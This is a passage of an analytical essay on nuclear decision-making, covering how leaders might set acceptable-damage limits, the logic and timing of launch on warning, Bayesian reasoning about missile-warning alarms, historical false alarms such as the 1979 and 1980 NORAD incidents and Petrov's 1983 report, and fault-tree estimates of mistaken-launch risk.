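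In the United States, a president could set a limit on acceptable damage in the written guidance that planners follow. Congress could make that limit easier or harder to meet by funding shelters and defences or refusing to. In a crisis, neither Congress nor the existing limit could bind the president, even if that president had set it. In other states, whoever controls the weapons would presumably have the authority to set the limit. Targeting staff and software contractors have no authority to decide how many of their fellow citizens may die, but they could end up doing so by choosing a default value that nobody above them checked.

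### What survival models count

Most of these models count deaths and damaged industry, and even these estimates are very uncertain. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a report for Congress, collected estimates by several government agencies. For a large Soviet attack on military and economic targets, the agencies estimated that 35 to 77 per cent of Americans would die if nobody evacuated. Much of the difference came from assumptions about shelter and about how many weapons exploded at ground level. If most people had left the cities first, the range was 10 to 43 per cent. Without evacuation, deaths from the same attack could therefore fall below or above a limit of half the population, depending on which agency's estimate was used.

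Whether a state finds damage acceptable can also depend on whether it counts deaths or lost industry. In Kent's study, when the share of the Soviet population surviving fell from 95 to 90 per cent, the share of industry surviving fell from 80 to 50 per cent. This would have been acceptable to a Soviet leader whose limit was 10 per cent dead, but not to one who cared about keeping the economy running.

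The bigger omission is what happens to the survivors. A calculation that covers only blast and fallout counts someone who leaves a shelter alive and starves the following winter as a survivor. The 1979 report acknowledged that it would be more meaningful to study national survival and recovery, but that these questions had "not even been properly formulated for analysis". The models it reviewed covered only one strike from each side. They could not assess whether survivors would have enough food and medicine, or how they would adapt to an unfamiliar society. In 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission had told the Net Evaluation Subcommittee that the combined effects of radiation, burns, poor diet and lack of medical care needed more study.

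Smoke from burning cities could add to a state's losses by rising high enough to block sunlight and cut harvests around the world. Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, mostly from hunger. The US National Academies' 2025 report on the environmental effects of nuclear war finds important uncertainties in how fires and smoke would affect climate, crops and people. If the smoke effect is anywhere near as large as Xia's team estimated, a state could exceed its own damage limit by burning enough of the enemy's cities, even if no warhead struck it in return, a possibility that none of the Cold War calculations above allowed for.

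### The same numbers under different rules

Even with perfect estimates, a limit on acceptable damage could take several forms, and the choice of form can determine the system's advice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader expects an attack and has two options. Waiting would leave 30 million dead. Striking first has a 0.8 probability of working, which would leave 8 million dead, and a 0.2 probability of failing, which would leave 90 million dead.

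Expected deaths from striking first = 0.8 × 8 million + 0.2 × 90 million = 24.4 million

| Rule | Advice |
|---|---|
| Choose the fewest expected deaths | Strike |
| Choose the best result in the likeliest case | Strike |
| Allow no outcome above 50 million | Wait |
| Allow no outcome above 25 million | Neither option passes |
| Allow no outcome above 100 million | Both pass, so the leader needs another rule |

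Both of the main rules can be defended. Minimising expected deaths takes every life and every probability into account, but it means accepting a one-in-five chance of 90 million deaths to reduce the expected toll by 5.6 million. A leader might reasonably refuse that risk if the country could recover from 30 million deaths but not from 90 million.

The ceiling of 50 million deaths rules out the gamble without taking the odds into account. It would still rule out the strike if the chance of failure were one in a thousand, when expected deaths would be only about 8 million. It also allows 49 million deaths but not 51 million, though no casualty model is nearly accurate enough to tell the two apart.

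The expected-deaths rule is fragile in another way, because waiting becomes the better option if the chance that the strike fails rises from 20 to 27 per cent. The example also assumes, as the 1961 memo did, that the war is coming. If waiting leads to 30 million deaths when the enemy attacks and none otherwise, striking first has the lower expected toll only if the leader is more than 81 per cent sure of the attack. None of the rules in the table counts the people the strike would kill on the other side. Including even 6 million of those deaths would reverse the first rule's result.

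### When the limit is a software setting

A programmer could build any of these rules into decision-support software with a few lines of code. A program using the 50 million ceiling might remove the first strike from the list before the leader saw it, while one using the expected-deaths rule might rank it first. Either ranking would look like the result of a calculation, and the leader would see little sign that someone had already made the moral choice, perhaps years earlier while planning for a different war.

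Deciding in advance how much damage to accept has some advantages. Officials can argue about a limit for months in peacetime, which a president with six minutes to decide can't do. A written rule is also easier to challenge than an instinct, and a leader without a stated limit will probably apply an unstated one under far worse conditions. These are good reasons for political leaders to debate the rule in advance and sign it, but they do little to justify hiding the result in a configuration file, where engineers may change it during an update or leave it alone for a decade because the program still runs.

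A safer design would keep every option visible, mark those that fail a limit, and name the person who set that limit. It could also rank the options under two or three rules. If the rankings agree, the leader can turn to other doubts, such as whether the attack is real. But better data may not settle a disagreement like the one in the example, and the leader then has to decide which risk the country should run. Public descriptions of the American planning software mention no ceiling on American deaths and don't explain how it would weigh those deaths if it ranked a president's options.

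## Launch on warning: deciding before the warheads arrive

Before choosing a response, a leader has to decide whether the country is under attack. Waiting for the first explosions would confirm the attack, but by then the country may have lost many of its missiles. Launch on warning means launching a retaliatory strike after sensors report an attack but before any warhead explodes. This avoids losing the missiles, but the leader has to rely on the sensors to know that the attack is real.

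The alternatives differ in how long the leader waits and what evidence is available by then.

| Policy | When the weapons leave | Evidence at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | Before the enemy launches | Intelligence that an attack is coming |
| Launch on warning | After the enemy launches, before any explosion | Sensor reports |
| Launch under attack | After the first explosions, with more warheads on the way | Sensor reports and explosions |
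| Ride-out | After the attack | The damage itself |
| Automatic retaliation | When a machine's conditions are met | Whatever the machine measures, with no fresh decision by a leader |

Official usage is less clear. Knight-Boyle lists launch on warning and launch under attack as separate terms, but for years the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms defined launch under attack as carrying out the war plan after warning and "prior to first impact", which also describes launch on warning. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) states that the United States can launch during "an ongoing nuclear attack" but "does not depend on a launch-under-attack policy". It defines neither phrase, so it is unclear whether a warhead has to explode first. The wording matters because "under attack" implies that the attack is certain.

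Most of the argument about launch on warning concerns missiles in silos. Bombers are an easier case because they can turn back. In October 1981 Ronald Reagan signed a directive telling the military not to rely on launching nuclear forces "in an irrevocable manner" on warning of a Soviet attack, but to be ready to send off the bombers.

### The time budget

A Russian ICBM takes just under 30 minutes to reach the United States. A missile from a submarine near the American coast might take 15 minutes or less. RAND's 1975 study allowed seven minutes between the decision to launch and the silo missiles reaching high altitude, so a president who wants to save those missiles has to decide at least seven minutes before impact.

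The table below also subtracts the time taken by the other steps. The flight times, the ten minutes for radar to detect an ICBM and the final seven minutes are rounded public estimates. The other figures are assumptions.

| Minutes | ICBM attack | Attack by a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Launch to radar confirmation | 10 | 5 |
| Assessment and emergency conference | 3 | 3 |
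| Briefing | 1 | 1 |
| Order, launch and climb | 7 | 7 |
| Left for the decision | 9 | −1 |

Blair estimates six minutes at most, less than the nine in the table, and any delay in finding the president would shorten that further. In the submarine case, the deadline passes before the briefing ends. A president who acted on satellite data alone, two minutes after launch, would have two minutes to decide but no radar confirmation. The silos are far inland and Washington is close to the sea, so the missiles with the shortest flights may threaten the president more than they threaten the ICBMs.

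Launching quickly might not save the missiles either. In the early 1980s strategists described a tactic called "pin-down", in which an attacker explodes submarine-launched warheads high above the silo fields every minute or so to keep the ICBMs from flying out. Cortino and Murphy point to a newer problem, hypersonic gliders such as Russia's Avangard, which are harder to track than ordinary warheads. Gliders also fly lower, so ground radars detect them later and the president has to wait longer for confirmation.

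### Two kinds of sensor

American warning officers look for agreement between the infrared satellites and the ground radars, a practice called "dual phenomenology". A 2011 Strategic Command instruction, SI 534-16, describes the practice in detail. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) summarises the redacted version that the Nautilus Institute obtained. Strategic Command may have replaced the instruction since 2011.

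The instruction divides warning into three roles. Detection means picking out a missile launch from a background that includes the aurora and sun glare. Discrimination means using the missile's origin and direction to work out whether it is a threat. Notification means sending the result to command centres. Staff can adjust the balance between performance in each role and false reports, but according to the instruction the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

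The instruction puts accuracy first in warnings of an attack on the United States because there is "little room for error". Commanders in a war zone may face short-range missiles with very short flight times, so they want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. The two warning systems share some satellites and ground stations. In peacetime, operators in the regional system must take two separate actions to release a report, which guards against accidents. In a crisis, when a mistaken report could do the most harm, the site commander can weaken this protection by reducing the requirement to one action.

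Requiring two sensors to agree greatly reduces false alarms if their errors are independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each sensor wrongly shows an attack in one hour out of 1,000. Both would then be wrong in the same hour about once in a million hours. If the software combining their data also has a fault that makes both show an attack in one hour out of 100,000, the rate rises to about 11 hours in a million, and the shared fault causes about 10 of those 11.

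Coverage can also be incomplete. The instruction rates a type of sensor "green" once it covers 75 per cent of a threat area, so two green systems could overlap on as little as half of the area.

Even when both sensors agree, they show only that something is flying, which could be a research rocket or a missile launched by accident. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, points out that judging whether a launch is a threat takes knowledge of the political and military situation. Agahi also reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to use AI to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data. Such software might remove many false alarms, but it could also weaken the protection that two sensors give, because a single program that had learned a wrong pattern could misread the data from both.

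The two-sensor rule governs how much confidence officers should have in a warning, but it does not limit the president's sole authority to order a launch.

### How likely is the alarm to be real?

Most alarms from a very reliable system can still be false if real attacks are rare enough. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why:

Chance that the alarm is real = (prior × detection rate) ÷ [(prior × detection rate) + ((1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)]

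The prior is the chance, before any alarm, that an attack will begin in a given hour. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks, and a false alarm passes every check in one hour out of 100,000, or about once in 11 years. In calm times, the prior is one in 10 million. Over a billion such hours, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

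Suppose that in a severe crisis the prior probability of an attack in any given hour rises to one in 10,000. A billion such hours would contain 100,000 attacks. The system would detect 99,000 of them and still produce about 10,000 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of the alarms would be real. The sensors and the picture on the screen are the same in both cases.

| Prior chance of attack in the hour | Chance that the alarm is real |
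|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

The prior comes from intelligence and judgement, and frightened officials may set it too high. Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told a Strategic Command symposium in August 2026 that he feared escalation from a regional war more than a surprise mass attack. He warned that one side could misread a military move as preparation for a total attack, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026). Such a misreading would raise the prior, and a false alarm could then seem to confirm it.

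The crisis example also assumes, optimistically, that the false-alarm rate stays constant. Moving forces, extra exercises and jamming could produce more strange signals, and operators who expect an attack may be quicker to interpret signals as one. If false alarms became ten times as common, the 91 per cent would fall to about 50.

### How sure should a leader be?

The answer depends on what the leader would lose by launching wrongly and gain by launching early. Let *L* be the loss from launching on a false alarm, and *G* the gain, in a real attack, from launching before impact rather than afterwards. If *p* is the chance that the attack is real, launching has the better expected result when

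*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

which is the same as

*p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*)

*L* is very large because launching on a false alarm would start the nuclear war that the leader feared. *G* is much smaller because the country could still retaliate with whatever survived. If *L* is 100 and *G* is 5, the threshold is 100/105, or about 95 per cent, so the leader should wait even in the crisis example, where the alarm is 91 per cent likely to be real.

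| What would survive a ride-out | *G*, with *L* at 100 | Certainty needed to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines able to do nearly everything the silo missiles could | 1 | 99% |
| Submarines able to do most of it | 5 | 95% |
| A much weaker force | 25 | 80% |
| Almost nothing | 100 | 50% |

Submarines reduce *G* because most of their warheads would survive and could reach many of the same targets as ICBMs. For the United States, *G* might be negative. Some of the enemy silos that American ICBMs hit would already be empty, and a large launch might provoke an attack on cities that the enemy had so far spared.

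The advice is sensitive to small changes in the prior. With the original rates and a threshold of 95 per cent, the leader should launch once the prior exceeds about one in 5,000. That is only twice the crisis figure, and no intelligence service could reliably tell the two apart. A formula like this can show how much certainty a launch would require, but using it as an automatic trigger would be dangerous.

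### What the enemy expects

The threshold leaves out what may be the option's main benefit, its effect on an enemy deciding whether to attack. Donelson tested this effect with the 1975 exchange model, in which country A looks for the best first strike against country B. This time A had 5,000 warheads, each almost certain to destroy the silo it was aimed at if it worked, and B had the same 2,100 launchers as before. The model did not represent time, so Donelson simulated launch on warning by cutting the reliability of A's warheads against launchers from 0.8 to 0.3, which left most of B's launchers able to retaliate.

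| | B rides out the attack | B launches on warning |
|---|---|---|
| A's warheads aimed at launchers | 2,100 | 0 |
| A's warheads aimed at B's economy | 2,900 | 5,000 |
| Share of A's economy destroyed | 56% | 84% |
| Share of B's economy destroyed | 72% | 83% |

A loses a smaller share of its economy than B does if B does not launch on warning, and a slightly larger share if B does. Donelson concluded that the policy improves B's deterrence against an accurate attacker but increases the damage to both sides if war comes. B's losses rise because A no longer has a reason to target B's launchers and aims all its warheads at B's economy.

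B's loss in a war rises from 72 to 83 per cent, so its expected loss falls only if the chance of war falls by more than 13 per cent. The model leaves out any wars that begin with a false alarm, which would make that reduction smaller. It also assumes that B has only one class of launchers, which A can attack. Submarines would preserve some of B's ability to retaliate without requiring a quick decision.

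### Should a country keep the option?

Defenders of launch on warning argue that, although silos are vulnerable, an enemy that expects to hit empty ones gains little by attacking them and has less reason to build more warheads for the purpose. Robert Widder called launch on warning "a counter to the arms race" in the title of a 1970 article in *Air University Review*. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government on weapons, argued around 1980 that launching under attack could address the vulnerability of the Minuteman missiles.

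The deterrence argument for launch on warning is sound if most of a country's nuclear weapons are missiles in silos. It is weaker for the United States, whose submarines already prevent an enemy from being confident of a successful first strike. Threatening to launch the silo missiles before they are hit then adds only a little to deterrence.

Defenders also reply that no rule requires a president to launch on a warning and that American forces can withstand an initial attack, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*. But if the forces can survive an attack, there is less reason to keep the option of launching before it arrives.

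Another defence is that if a country took its missiles off alert, an enemy might attack in a crisis before they were ready again, as the Pentagon warned in its 2010 nuclear review. This is a serious objection to removing warheads or disabling missiles, but a much weaker one to a presidential rule that no ICBM will launch before a nuclear explosion has confirmed the attack. The missiles would stay ready, and an enemy could not be sure that the president would keep to the rule, so much of the deterrent effect would remain. For the same reason, the rule would do little to reassure the enemy.

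Critics include Blair and William Perry, a former secretary of defense who has called for the United States to scrap its ICBMs. Their case has four premises:

1. A false alarm could pass all the checks.
2. The president would have too little time to discover the mistake.
3. Nobody could recall the missiles.
4. Waiting would cost little because the submarines would survive.

Strategic Command's own instruction makes the first premise hard to deny, and the third is a fact about the missiles. Defenders can answer the second by pointing out that a president may wait, but waiting is in effect a decision not to use the option.

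The fourth premise is the most important. Submarines can retaliate after an attack only if someone with authority survives and can reach them. An attack that killed the president and cut the radio links might prevent retaliation even if every submarine survived. Cortino and Murphy note that experts often question whether the communications would survive. The risk of losing them is a better reason to launch quickly than the loss of the silos, but launching sooner is a poor remedy. More survivable command posts and links would make waiting safer without making a mistaken launch more likely.

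For the United States, critics of launching ICBMs on warning have the stronger argument, provided that at least one route for orders would survive an attack. There may still be reasons to keep the missiles, since they have other uses, including forcing an attacker to use warheads on hundreds of silos. The critics' argument also may not apply to countries with fewer submarines or weaker communications.

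### Where the nuclear powers stand

The United States keeps the option of launching on warning but officially does not depend on it. According to a 2024 Department of Defense report, the ICBMs remain on day-to-day alert, and the president's guidance from that year requires the Pentagon to keep reducing "any potential pressure" to launch during an attack. The department also promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision. In 1997 Robert Bell, a White House official, said the policy was to confirm an attack "with actual detonations before retaliating", a commitment that does not appear in the 2024 report.

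The review that Colby previewed in August 2026 may change the guidance, but he said that it was not meant for the public (Department of War, *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, 2026). He also said that the country must have "secure second-strike forces". Such forces would make early launch less necessary, but his statement does not limit when a president may use them.

Under Russia's deterrence policy of November 2024, reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies could justify nuclear use. The policy permits a launch before impact but does not require one. Vladimir Putin said in 2018 that Russia would strike back once it knew for certain that missiles were on their way. Russia depends more on land-based missiles than the United States does, which tends to make *G* larger. However, some of those missiles are mobile and harder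 to hit.

China is moving towards what American officials call "early warning counterstrike". The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes this as similar to launch on warning and says China probably made progress towards it in 2024. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably confirm the alert. In December 2024 Chinese forces launched several ICBMs in quick succession, a skill they would need to launch before impact. The Pentagon expects them to keep refining and practising the capability for the rest of the decade.

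Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, argues that the sensors and command chain are better evidence of the change in Chinese doctrine than the growing number of warheads. The missiles matter too, but the evidence about them is less certain. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles to support early warning counterstrike. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that the Federation of American Scientists could not confirm this from commercial satellite images, though the Pentagon may have other intelligence. Korda also notes the Pentagon's finding that corruption had left some silos with malfunctioning lids, which could prevent their missiles from launching on warning.

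Chinese military texts have implied that launching while enemy missiles are in the air is compatible with China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. But if the alarm were false, China would be striking first without knowing it.

The threshold calculation suggests why China might want the option to launch on warning and why its adoption is worrying. A country with a smaller force that fears losing most of its missiles has a larger *G*, so it would need less certainty before launching. If *G* were 25, the threshold would be 80 per cent, and a leader who was 91 per cent certain of an attack, as in the invented crisis, would launch, while a leader with a *G* of 5 would wait. China's warning system is also newer, and outsiders do not know how often it produces false alarms.

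Korda thinks China's use of satellites and radars resembles the American and Russian practice of checking one kind of sensor against another. This practice should help when a sensor is faulty, but not when a real missile's purpose is unclear. Advance notice of test launches addresses the second problem more directly. China notified the United States before it fired an unarmed ICBM into the Pacific in September 2024, but according to the Department of Defense it did not notify Japan or the Philippines. The department also reports that China has shown no interest in discussing a regular launch notification system with the United States.

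## False alarms: what happened and how often to expect them

Warning systems often raise false alarms, and officers dismiss nearly all of them at the lowest level. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 3,703 routine conferences among American warning officers in the 18 months to June 1980, and 147 more about detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior commanders. No "missile attack conference", which brings in the president, had ever been held at the time of the report.

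Of the five best-known false alarms, one came from a broken part and one from test data in a working system. In the other three, sensors detected something real, and computers or people misread it.

### A broken part: June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and ICBMs, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The count soon jumped to 200. The command's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but within two minutes they had also ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Screens at the Pentagon later showed 220 ICBMs as having already landed.

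Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the fault to Jimmy Carter in the Department of Defense memo *False Missile Alert* (1980). NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to confirm that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A minicomputer had begun replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's staff never saw the false numbers because their own display received its data by another route.

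Within minutes, officers doubted that the attack was real. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers didn't follow a pattern expected of a real attack, and each command post was shown a different attack. No bomber taxied or took off. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under standing procedures, such a conference triggered further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

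NORAD added a software check to catch the error. On 6 June, while staff were running the system in the same configuration to find the fault, the 2s reappeared. The check missed them, and bomber crews started their engines again.

Investigators blamed the false alarm on a 46-cent chip, which popular accounts say nearly started a nuclear war. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). NORAD had been continuously sending other command posts what was in effect a blank attack warning, and it could not see what they were receiving. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributed the failure to insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. A cheap part was bound to fail eventually, and the system's design allowed that failure to produce a false warning of a missile attack.

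NORAD changed the format of the test messages, added error checks and installed a display of what it was sending. Strategic Air Command had required its duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. In most conditions, the officer now had to first compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors.

### Test data in a live system: November 1979

On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack fed its data into NORAD's live warning display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false. This error was more dangerous than the random 2s because the simulation was designed to look like a real attack.

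*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) contains Brown's account to Carter and a covering note by Odom, a White House military assistant. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. They judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him.

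Kimball's later account, *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), adds that American bomber and missile forces "went on full alert". But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft was activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had a reason to be reassuring, but his memo was top secret and Carter could have checked it. Missile crews may still have received preliminary launch warnings, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports.

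The story that someone loaded the wrong tape is also doubtful. NORAD's commander, James Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Brown had already assured Carter that a new rule on connecting test computers had made a recurrence impossible. NORAD then moved testing to a separate site for $16 million. This was a better safeguard because it did not depend on knowing exactly what had gone wrong.

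The best-known story about the November 1979 false alarm may actually describe the one on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Gates wrote that a call woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. with a report of 250 Soviet missiles, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the story in November 1979, but the details fit June 1980 at least as well, since that alarm did begin in the early morning and the fault was filling displays with 2s.

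### Real detections, wrongly read

On 5 October 1960, the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland produced an alarm at level five, then the highest, days after it began operating. The radar had detected the rising moon. The moon's echoes took 2.6 seconds to return, but on the screens they looked just like echoes from much nearer missiles, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*.

Ray's official *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* says that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no points of impact. The moon also took 20 minutes to climb from the radar's lower beam to its upper one. Engineers then stopped moon echoes from reaching the computer. *Time* described "a frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on runways. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) notes that some accounts describe panic and others a calm check of the system. Ray's version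 is better sourced, though an Air Force historian had little reason to emphasize panic.

Other real objects caused two of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast tracked a falling rocket body and reported it with high confidence as a submarine missile that would land off Oregon. William Odom joined the call at 4 a.m. In a memo that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), he called it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat its confidence in the system and to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

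The Soviet case is the most famous, but the evidence for it is much thinner, mainly the later recollections of Stanislav Petrov and a few other officers. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty at the control centre for the Soviet warning satellites, south of Moscow. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the information highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently registered as rocket engines, and engineers rewrote the program meant to filter out such reflections.

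Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report it. He had no authority to launch anything, and accounts that say he refused an order to launch are wrong. If he had reported a real attack, his report would have gone to senior officers, who could have waited for the radars to confirm it. But they would have had only minutes to decide, at a time of great tension with the United States. Because Petrov reported a false alarm, they did not have to make that decision.

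On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but it resembled an American submarine-launched missile, and a single missile could have been meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers tracking the rocket could see within minutes that it was not heading for Russia.

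*New Paper*, from GCRI, a research group that studies global catastrophes, cites this alarm as a case in which mistaken nuclear war came close. The alarm probably reached a higher level of command than any of the others, but the public evidence does not show that Yeltsin seriously considered launching. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow to exchange launch data, but it never opened.

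### What better software could prevent

GAO judged that the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 were preventable. A test system that isn't connected to the live system cannot put a simulated attack on the live system's screens, and a program can check each outgoing message against the data used to produce it. But GAO expected mistaken reports of launches to recur because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

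Software can also remove a known source of error, as it did with the moon and probably with the sunlit clouds, but engineers wrote each filter after the false alarm it addressed. At Thule they later dealt with electrical interference from passing vehicles, and then with satellites and their fragments. A program trained on past data would have had the same difficulty in 1960, because nobody had yet recorded the moon through that radar. A filter that is too broad could also discard a real missile.

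Frequent false alarms can also be dangerous because people stop believing the warnings. In a 1958 test of the radar line across the Arctic, one type of radar set off about 9,750 alarms, of which operators judged 14 per cent genuine. Another type produced as many as four false alarms a minute, and its operators lost confidence in it (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975, *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*). Better software would help with this problem. In 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause a real warning to be ignored.

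The radar correctly detected the Norwegian rocket, but its crew had not received the letter Norway had sent about the launch, so better software would not have helped.

### From alarms to a probability

No country has launched a nuclear weapon by mistake, so researchers can't estimate the chance from past launches. Instead, they break the event into steps, some of which have happened. They often use a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a mistaken launch to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Analysts multiply the probabilities of failures that must all occur and add the probabilities of routes that would each be enough, with a small correction for overlap.

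For a launch on a false alarm, a simple version is:

Mistaken launches per year = serious alarms per year × chance that the alarm reaches the leader unresolved × chance that the leader then believes it × chance that a leader who believes it launches

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The table below uses the actual alarm rate from 1979 and early 1980, when four alarms in 18 months led to threat assessment conferences. All the other numbers are invented.

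| Step | In calm times | In a severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Serious alarms per year | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Alarm reaches the leader unresolved | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Leader believes it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Leader who believes it launches | 1 in 10 | 1 in 4 |
| Mistaken launches per year | 0.00027 | 0.033 |

The rate is about one launch in 3,700 years in calm periods and about one in 30 years in a severe crisis. No single step becomes more than ten times as likely in a crisis, but together the increases raise the rate 125-fold. With these numbers, one month of severe crisis per decade adds about as much risk as all the calm months combined, so applying the calm rate throughout would miss about half the total risk.

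Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) modelled two opposite errors, launching on a false alarm and failing to respond to a real attack. A change that makes one less likely can make the other more likely. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) compared the time needed to dismiss an alarm with the time left to launch. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, combined fault trees with Poisson processes, which describe events that occur at random but at a steady average rate.

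Barrett and colleagues used their model to compare remedies and found that the risk fell if each country kept its missile submarines further from the other's coast, which would allow more time to check an alarm, or lowered its alert level for part of the time. But they did not recommend either step without further study of its effect on other risks, including deliberate war. A later working paper, *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018), covered nuclear war from any cause.

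Engineers use similar methods for nuclear power stations and spacecraft, but Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, warns of significant challenges in applying them to deterrence. Unlike the failure rate of a valve, how often a frightened president would believe an alarm can't be measured by repeated testing. It has to be estimated by judgement, and the calculated risk changes in proportion to that estimate. The models are therefore more useful for comparing remedies than for stating the risk. Governments seem to have rarely used them even for that, since RAND found no sign that the United States consistently used any one method to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

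### What a record without launches can show

In the 66 years since the Thule radar began operating, no country has launched a nuclear weapon on a false alarm. If the chance of such a launch is the same every year, call it *p*, then:

Chance of 66 years without a mistaken launch = (1 − *p*)⁶⁶

| Chance per year | Chance of a clean record for 66 years | Chance of at least one mistaken launch in the next 50 years |
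|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 92% |
| 1% | 52% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.5% |

The record of 66 years without a mistaken launch is good evidence against a risk as high as 5 per cent a year. It does little to separate 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent, because a clean record would be unsurprising at either rate. Yet over the next 50 years, an annual risk of 1 per cent would mean a 39 per cent chance of a mistaken launch, compared with 5 per cent for an annual risk of 0.1 per cent. The real risk has also changed with tensions, technology and the number of countries involved, so the 66 years can't be treated as repeated trials with the same odds. The record is also subject to survivorship bias, because a war that killed most of the people who might study it would have left few to observe the failure.

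We can learn even less about the last steps from the American conferences. All four serious alarms in 1979 and 1980 ended before reaching the president, but there would be a 1 in 16 chance of that even if each alarm had an even chance of going further.

### Good checks or good luck?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980. The machines had produced false information, and people had "correctly evaluated it". Brown reached much the same conclusion about November 1979. The evidence for this reading is strong but limited. In both cases the sensors contradicted the display, officers noticed within minutes, and several command posts could compare what they were seeing. Starting a bomber's engines also falls far short of sending it to attack. These checks were part of the design, so another crew would probably have reached the same conclusion.

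Officials were less confident in private than this suggests. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that the situation was "very serious" and that the latest alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of complacency about false alerts. Hart and Goldwater themselves noticed an "air of confusion" after officers had decided the June data were wrong, and asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. GAO later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

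According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks officials learned too little because they blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes. He also thinks the outcome could have been worse if a Soviet missile test had coincided with a false alarm, or if relations had been tenser. Such a coincidence is plausible, since the Soviet training launches of March 1980 came four months after the simulated attack appeared on NORAD's screens. If they had come on the same morning, the satellites would have shown real missiles, and officers would have lost their best reason for dismissing the display.

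The United States also could not control the Soviet reaction. In 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces preparing for an attack and respond in kind. An official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

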